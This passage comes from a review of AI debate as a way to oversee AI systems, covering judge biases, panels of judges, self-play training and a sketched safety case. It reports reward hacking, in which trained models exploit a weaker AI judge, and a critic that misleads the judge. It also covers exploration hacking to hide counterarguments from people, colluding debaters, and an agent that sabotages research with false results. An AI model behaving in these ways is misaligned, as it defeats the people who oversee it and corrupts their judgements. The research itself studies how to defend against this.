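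Only 30% of participants could say which side the researchers had altered, and only 11% could name the bias. Those who identified the altered side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else, so spotting the technique may reduce its effect.

Judges were also more accurate when the truthful side spoke first (63%) than when it spoke second (41%). They chose the first speaker in about six debates out of ten, whether or not that speaker was truthful, and their overall accuracy was not far above 50%. Differences between the four stories may account for some of this gap, because the researchers kept the speaking order fixed within each story.

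AI judges also have order effects, sometimes in the opposite direction. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku usually favoured the second speaker when the debaters spoke in turn. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), Yang, Hou and Yang had AI judges compare pairs of answers, then compare them again in reverse order. The small model Qwen3-1.7B changed its verdict in 32% of cases, and MiniMax-M2.7, a much more accurate judge, still did so in 14.7%. Having the debaters speak simultaneously and judging both orders, as Carro and colleagues did, removes most of this problem but doesn't correct a preference for length or jargon.

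A judge's existing beliefs can also cause systematic errors. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues argue in *Confirmation Bias* that such biases are a problem for scalable oversight in general, and they reanalyse earlier work in which a simple protocol had seemed to help. Liu and colleagues found that participants who explained their verdict by physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who relied on other things, such as motive or opportunity. This doesn't show that telling judges to look for physical evidence would help, since better judges may look for it anyway.

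### What the debaters themselves believe

A debater assigned a false answer isn't necessarily lying, because it may believe the answer. In a 2025 study of debaters' beliefs, Carro's group therefore asked four models for their own views before they debated. The questions were moral dilemmas and other contentious questions, such as whether a character should do their duty or seek retribution. The group asked each question several times and in different wordings, and kept the 145 to which each model gave consistent answers.

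All four models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. The researchers take this as evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Yet when GPT-5-chat compared individual arguments without seeing the debates, it rated those that went against a model's beliefs as clearer and more relevant. A judge who favors clear and relevant arguments may therefore favor ones the debater doesn't believe.

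If sincerity makes a debater persuasive, debate should favour what the debaters believe, whether or not it is true. This would be a particular problem for two copies of a model that share a misconception, because the copy defending the truth would be arguing against its own belief while the other argued sincerely for the error. Debaters with different beliefs could each argue sincerely, but this study could not test whether judges would then be more accurate, because its questions had no agreed answers.

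The debaters also did not always take the side they believed. When the researchers described a judge whose outlook conflicted with a model's view, the model often chose to defend the judge's side. Without a description, it rarely abandoned its own. If debaters are free to pick their answers, both might therefore pick the one they expect the judge to like, and the judge would hear no case for the alternative.

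The judge in the actual debates had instructions to be objective, but its verdicts on each question varied little. When the debaters spoke simultaneously, it gave 24 verdicts per question, and on average 84.5% of them went to the same side, regardless of which models argued or which side each defended. The judge's own opinions, or the inherent strength of one side's case, seem to have mattered more than the debaters' skill.

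### Panels of judges

A vote among several judges can be more reliable than one verdict. If three judges are each right 60% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 64.8% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers accuracy to 35.2%.

In Carro and colleagues' human experiments, the accuracy of group votes rose from 43.1% before debate to 62.5% after it. When each vote counted in proportion to the judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest final accuracy for people in the study. Under this rule, one judge with a confidence of 90 outvotes two with 40 each. The rule works because confident judges were right more often.

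Most of this improvement came from the debate rather than the vote. The researchers formed the voting groups from the judges who had read a debate, and individually those judges were right 61.3% of the time. A plain vote added only about one point to that, and weighting about four. If the judges had made their errors independently, a vote among three would have been right about 67% of the time. The plain vote probably fell short of this because judges who read the same debate fell for some of the same arguments.

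Discussing the debate did not measurably improve judges' accuracy. People who discussed it in groups were right 63.0% of the time beforehand and 62.2% afterward. In groups of one person and two AI models, the person's accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The main obstacle for AI judges is that their errors are correlated. Yang and colleagues asked one model for several verdicts on the same pair of answers and found error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax judges. By the formula in the last section, five votes with a correlation of 0.95 are worth about 1.04 independent votes. Qwen3-1.7B was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Predictions that assumed independent errors were typically off by about eight percentage points on this test, while those that allowed for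 the correlation were off by less than one.

Using different models didn't make the votes independent either. Yang and colleagues' mixed juries also did worse than independent voters would have. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested panels of three drawn from the five best of 16 small models. The best single judge was right 89.55% of the time, and the panels added only 0.06 percentage points. These judges could see a reference answer, so their task was easier than judging a debate.

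Discussion among AI judges can help a weak one. When Yang and colleagues paired Qwen3-4B with the stronger GLM-5.1, the pair's accuracy rose by 24 points during the discussion, to 89.7%. GLM-5.1 alone scored 90.0%, so the weaker judge seems to have learned from the stronger one without making the pair more accurate than the stronger judge alone. This is uncertain because the program counted responses it couldn't read as votes for the first answer or for the judge's earlier choice, and didn't record how often this happened. Discussion lowered accuracy in every arrangement that Laddha and colleagues tested.

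Carro and colleagues found that the effect of discussion depended on who was on the panel. Their uniform panels were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, some of which were told to hold the false general belief. For the diverse panels, they mixed five models and gave the judges different personas.

| Panel of seven AI judges | Accuracy after debate | Accuracy after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 50.9% | 48.1% |
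| Diverse | 58.3% | 64.3% |

The reason seems to be conformity. In uniform panels of three, judges in the minority changed their answer in 25.1% of cases, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the minority gave way in 53.8% of cases, and accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%.

In uniform panels of seven, judges in the minority did not give way more readily when they were wrong. Those with the true general belief gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time, while those with the false belief switched to a right answer only 8.6% of the time. In diverse panels, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%, so these panels were much better at distinguishing dissenters who were right from those who were wrong.

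This is the clearest evidence so far that diversity among judges helps, but it doesn't show which kind of diversity helped, since the models and the personas varied together. The study tested voting only in uniform panels, where it was safer than discussion, although its gains were small enough to be due to chance. Going from three judges to seven made no reliable difference in any arrangement.

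## Training debaters to win

The theorems about debate describe what happens at equilibrium, and a developer has to train debaters until they reach it. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that a winning honest strategy can exist without a model ever finding it.

### The training loop

In self-play, one model writes the speeches for both debaters, Alice and Bob, with a different prompt for each role. The judge's verdict becomes the reward. If the judge votes eight times and picks Alice six times, Alice's reward is 0.75 and Bob's is 0.25. Training then adjusts the model's weights so that it is more likely to produce speeches like those that earned higher rewards than usual. Over many debates, both debaters improve, so each faces a stronger opponent.

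Training reinforces only what a model tries, so a debater that never tries an argument can't learn that the argument wins. Two debaters can also cycle through the same strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, where a player who switches to paper teaches the opponent to play scissors. A steady win rate doesn't rule this out, because debaters that change at the same pace keep winning equally often.

Lechner and colleagues study a version of the loop in which questions arrive one at a time. One debater proposes an answer, and then both argue. The debaters don't know in advance what the judge will accept, and afterward they see only the verdict, never the right answer. In some such cases, debaters that try to defeat each other can't learn the right answers, while debaters that cooperate by raising objections in good faith learn them after a fixed number of mistakes.

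Wrong verdicts can do more damage here than wrong labels do in ordinary learning, where a good learner's error rate eventually falls to about the share of labels that are wrong. Lechner and colleagues prove that for any number *d* above 1, there are problems a learner can master with *d* mistakes under a perfect judge, but only with on the order of *d* × *k* mistakes when *k* verdicts are wrong. If *d* is 10 and the judge is wrong in 1% of debates, the debaters might keep being wrong in roughly 10%. This is a worst case, and judges may do less harm in practice.

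### Regret in a very large game

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, propose to approach equilibrium by minimising regret. A player's regret is the difference between what it earned and what it would have earned by always using the one action that turned out best. Suppose a debater can open with a quotation or an analogy, and the judge would have given these scores in four debates:

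| Opening | Debate 1 | Debate 2 | Debate 3 | Debate 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| Analogy | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.8 |

The debater used the analogy in debates 1 and 3 and the quotation in the other two, so it earned 2.1. Its regret is 0.7, or 0.175 per debate. Economists call this external regret. Internal regret is what the debater would have gained by replacing one action with another every time it used the first, and it matters mainly in games that aren't zero-sum.

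If both players in a zero-sum game have an average regret of at most 0.01, neither could gain more than 0.02 by changing strategy against the other's average play. So as regret per debate approaches zero, average play approaches equilibrium. This result applies to average play over all of training, but a developer normally keeps only the final model. Two players who cycle evenly through rock, paper and scissors are at equilibrium on average, although each move is easy to beat.

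Training debaters to win is difficult because there are so many possible speeches. *AI Safety by Debate via Regret Minimization* (Chen et al., 2023) puts the number of strategies at perhaps 2¹⁰⁰⁰, far too many for standard algorithms, which have to consider every one. The paper therefore assumes that an AI system can find the best reply to everything the opponent has done so far. Even with such replies, an efficient algorithm can still build up regret on the order of the square root of the number of strategies, or about 10¹⁵⁰ here.

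The debater can avoid this by adding a random amount to each strategy's past score before choosing, which makes its choice harder for an opponent to predict. Over *T* debates with *N* strategies, total regret then grows no faster than a constant multiple of √(*T* × ln *N*). For 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, ln *N* is about 693, so 69,300 debates would reduce the average regret to about 0.1 or less if that constant were 1.

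Hazan said that the full algorithm, which controls both kinds of regret, was not yet practical. Chen and colleagues tested only whether randomness helps, using copies of GPT-3.5 to debate 100 reading questions without training the debaters. The judge chose the right answer more often when the researchers added noise to the scores the debaters saw and let the debaters vary their wording (p = 0.045). This was the best of three variants, so the gain may be due to chance. The theory also leaves much of the problem to the AI system that finds the best replies, since learning to find good replies is a large part of the purpose of training.

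### The first trained debaters

An early attempt to train debaters, which Radhakrishnan described in Anthropic's *Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael obtained a small improvement. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to debate questions about short stories that the judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, couldn't see. For each speech, they had the model generate two versions and continued the debate to its end from each one. They then trained the model to be more likely to produce the version that left the judge more confident in the model's side.

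After training to win debates, the model's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge became four percentage points more accurate. Training a consultant to persuade the same judge raised its success rate from 36% to 50% without making the judge any more accurate. The trained debaters also quoted nearly twice as much of the story as before, while the consultants seem to have quoted less.

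The opponent's rebuttals added little to judges' accuracy. Averaged over training, judges were right 77% of the time after debates, 75% after reading two consultants who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches, and 68% after reading one consultant. Most of debate's advantage over a single consultant therefore came from presenting a case for each side. The experiment is a weaker test of debate than the original proposal calls for, because the debaters were assigned their answers and the judge did not have the text.

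### Training against a judge that makes mistakes

A model that trains on a judge's verdicts can also learn to exploit the judge's errors, so that its reward rises while its answers get worse, which is called reward hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether an opponent prevents this. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, using the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a judge that did not change during training. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The model started slightly below that and soon surpassed the judge.

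In the baseline, Alice writes a solution and the judge votes eight times on whether her final answer is right. In the debate version, Bob writes a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words before the judge votes, and he receives the share of the votes that Alice doesn't. Alice and Bob run on the same weights and can reason privately before they write. For comparison, the researchers also trained a model with the answer key as the reward. In the other versions, they used it only to measure results.

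They measured reward hacking by the Matthews correlation coefficient between the judge's verdicts and the truth, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. Suppose Alice gets 75 of 100 problems right, and the judge approves 70 of the right answers and 10 of the 25 wrong ones. The judge is right 85% of the time and the coefficient is 0.58. If the judge later approves 74 right answers and 24 wrong ones, it is still right 75% of the time, but the coefficient falls to 0.08 because its approval is now almost uninformative about whether an answer is right.

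| Source of reward | Runs | Peak accuracy on new problems | Accuracy after the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 3 | 72.6% | Fell |
| Judge with a critic | 4 | 74.7% | Stayed level |
| Answer key | 1 | 77.3% | Stayed level |

At its peak, debate closed 45% of the gap between the baseline and the answer key. The researchers estimated a 99.9% probability that debate's peak was really higher than the baseline's, but acknowledge that this is too confident because they counted repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

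The difference after the peak matters more, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so can't stop training there. In the baseline, about 90% of Alice's solutions exploited the judge in the same way by 30% of the way through training, and almost all of them did by 60%. With a critic, Alice didn't develop this behaviour, and the judge's judgements stayed correlated with the truth for much longer.

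Kenton and colleagues also looked for signs of equilibrium by having each version of Alice debate slightly earlier and later versions of Bob. Alice improved until about 40% of the way through training, and Bob until about 25%. After that, neither made consistent progress and the researchers saw no clear cycling. This suggests training had settled, though possibly on strategies that were not the best available.

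When the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than 50 words, the baseline exploited it sooner. Adding a critic helped, and letting Alice reply to the critic raised accuracy nearly to the level the stronger judge had reached with a critic alone. The reply made no difference with the stronger judge, which was already resisting exploitation.

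Rewards also outweighed instructions. When a prompt told Alice to give wrong answers, she did so at first, but training brought her accuracy back to nearly the usual peak. The standard prompt told Bob to confirm correct solutions, which he often did early in training but rarely did later, because attacking earned him more reward. The first result is only mildly reassuring, because an instruction to lie is probably easier to train away than a goal the model has learned.

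### When the critic exploits the judge

Bob can exploit the judge too. In preliminary runs without word limits, he won on almost all problems. Alice's accuracy collapsed in those runs, according to Brown-Cohen and Kenton's blog post, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Kenton and colleagues think debate training leads to this by default unless developers restrict the players. The word limits prevented it, but they may also prevent Bob from explaining a subtle error.

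Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept some dishonesty from Bob because the developer keeps only Alice's first answer once training is over. They compare him to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts. Their aim is narrower than in the 2018 proposal, where the hope was that both debaters would be honest. With this narrower aim, training can succeed even if the judge's verdicts are poor. Suppose the judge approves 10% of Alice's right solutions and 4% of her wrong ones. Right solutions are still rewarded more often, so her accuracy can rise. But if a solution was 50% likely to be right before the verdict, a rejection lowers that only to 48%.

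Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained a model to solve mathematics problems with a weaker AI as the judge, and something similar happened. The model's solutions became more accurate while its critic increasingly misled the judge. Kenton and colleagues compare this experiment with their own. The two may have turned out differently because Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of the problems before training, and the researchers had limited how long it could reason.

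Bob may have more trouble convincing the judge than finding errors. When Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to reward Bob for saying whether a fixed model's solutions were right, he learned to do it reasonably well. He improved only slowly when they rewarded him for getting the judge to reach the right verdict. So the judge's willingness to check what the critic says may be the harder of Elasky and colleagues' two conditions to meet in training.

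Researchers disagree on whether the critic has to learn at all. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment used a less expensive substitute for training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each of 28 programming, puzzle and formal proof questions, and 50 critiques of each solution. The group then calculated what would happen if the solver and the critic each picked their most successful entry from a random sample. On the programming questions, choosing the solution the judge liked best lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed this, but choosing better critiques made no measurable difference.

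Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found that a critic that didn't learn was no better than the baseline. One possible explanation is that picking the best of ten or twenty solutions can't produce strategies that the model would almost never use. Long training can, and a fixed critic can't counter them. Arcadia Alignment also suggests that a better critic might help only under more optimization pressure.

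Nobody has yet shown that training can reach the equilibrium of prover-estimator debate. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports an attempt with Llama models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% in the main experiment, and the prover barely changed during training. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the game's incentives and the way models learn. But the models were small, the debates were shallow and the prover often split claims into unrelated subclaims, so this is weak evidence about what larger models could do.

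### What a safety case would need

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular way. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. They define honesty as giving correct answers. The developer has to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to the best equilibrium of the game.
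2. At that equilibrium, the system rarely gives a wrong answer.
3. Its error rate stays low while the company uses it.
4. The remaining errors can't add up to an unacceptable outcome.

The first claim requires a proof that such an equilibrium exists for debaters with realistic computing power. The theorem on prover-estimator debate partly provides this, for stable arguments. Training must then converge, as it seems to have done in Kenton and colleagues' experiment. Finally, the debaters must not have settled on worse strategies because they deliberately avoided ones that would have earned more reward. A debater might do this, which is called exploration hacking, to keep a good counterargument hidden from people. Buhl and colleagues know of no reliable way to rule it out. Among other things, they suggest continuing to train Bob while Alice stays fixed, to see whether her reward falls.

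To support the second claim, Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary process that works through every argument and counterargument and has a judge check each line. Debate must give nearly the same answers as this process, and the process must usually be right. The stability condition also applies here: small errors along the way must not change the outcome. Buhl and colleagues cite no evidence that this condition holds, but if it fails in prover-estimator debate, the system should become less useful rather than dishonest.

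The process also needs judges without large systematic errors. The evidence on this is mostly unfavourable, both from the human judges in the last section and from the critic that won almost every debate. During training, a model would stand in for the human judges, so it must predict their decisions accurately and not side with the debaters.

The third claim relies on continuing to train the system on debates about its actual work. The steady accuracy in Kenton and colleagues' experiment slightly supports this, although the problems there were all of the same kind. For the fourth claim, the agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed time, perhaps 12 hours, and sends back a research paper before the company resets everything. The company holds several debates about the paper and uses it only if it survives all of them. If a false paper had an independent 20% chance of surviving each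 debate, it would have a 0.8% chance of surviving three. If the debaters and the judge made the same mistakes each time, the chance would still be 20%.

Buhl and colleagues don't think current techniques can support a strong argument of this kind. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) raises a broader objection to alignment safety cases. Engineers in industries with long experience of safety cases use them to identify and reduce hazards throughout a system's life, but work on alignment rarely does this.

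The argument also requires both debaters to try to win. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, like Irving, rely on starting with models that aren't misaligned enough to collude. Training then rewards the models for opposing each other.

### Opposed rewards, shared blind spots

Debaters trained by self-play have opposed rewards but share their knowledge and many of their blind spots, and training can strengthen a mistake they share. Suppose Alice usually misreads a certain kind of problem, and Bob and the judge misread it the same way. Her wrong answer might earn a reward of 0.9, and the right answer, when she happens to give it, only 0.3. Training will then make the wrong answer more common. Now suppose a different Bob could expose the misreading and won whenever he did. He would have to expose it in more than two-thirds of debates before the right answer earned more.

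Even so, the critic in Kenton and colleagues' experiment improved Alice's accuracy. Shared blind spots could partly explain why debate levelled off below the answer key, but the researchers don't know the cause. Their judge also came from the same model family, so it may have had some of the same blind spots.

Training two separate copies of a model would let each specialise in its role and stop training in one role from interfering with the other. But it would double the memory needed, and the copies would start with the same knowledge, so only training would make them differ. Guan and Hou used separate copies, but their experiment was too small to show whether this helped.

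Debaters built from two different models would start with different knowledge and errors, but the stronger model might win whichever side was right. If Kenton and colleagues are right that the critic has to learn alongside Alice, a developer probably couldn't just borrow a finished model from another company as the critic.

None of these experiments trained models from different families to defeat each other before a judge. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, train models to use other reasoning they encounter in a discussion, but the discussion is cooperative. Mixed groups are uncommon even without training. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a survey mainly of cooperative discussions, found that 81.5% of approaches used the same base model for every participant and 27.8% mixed models; some did both.
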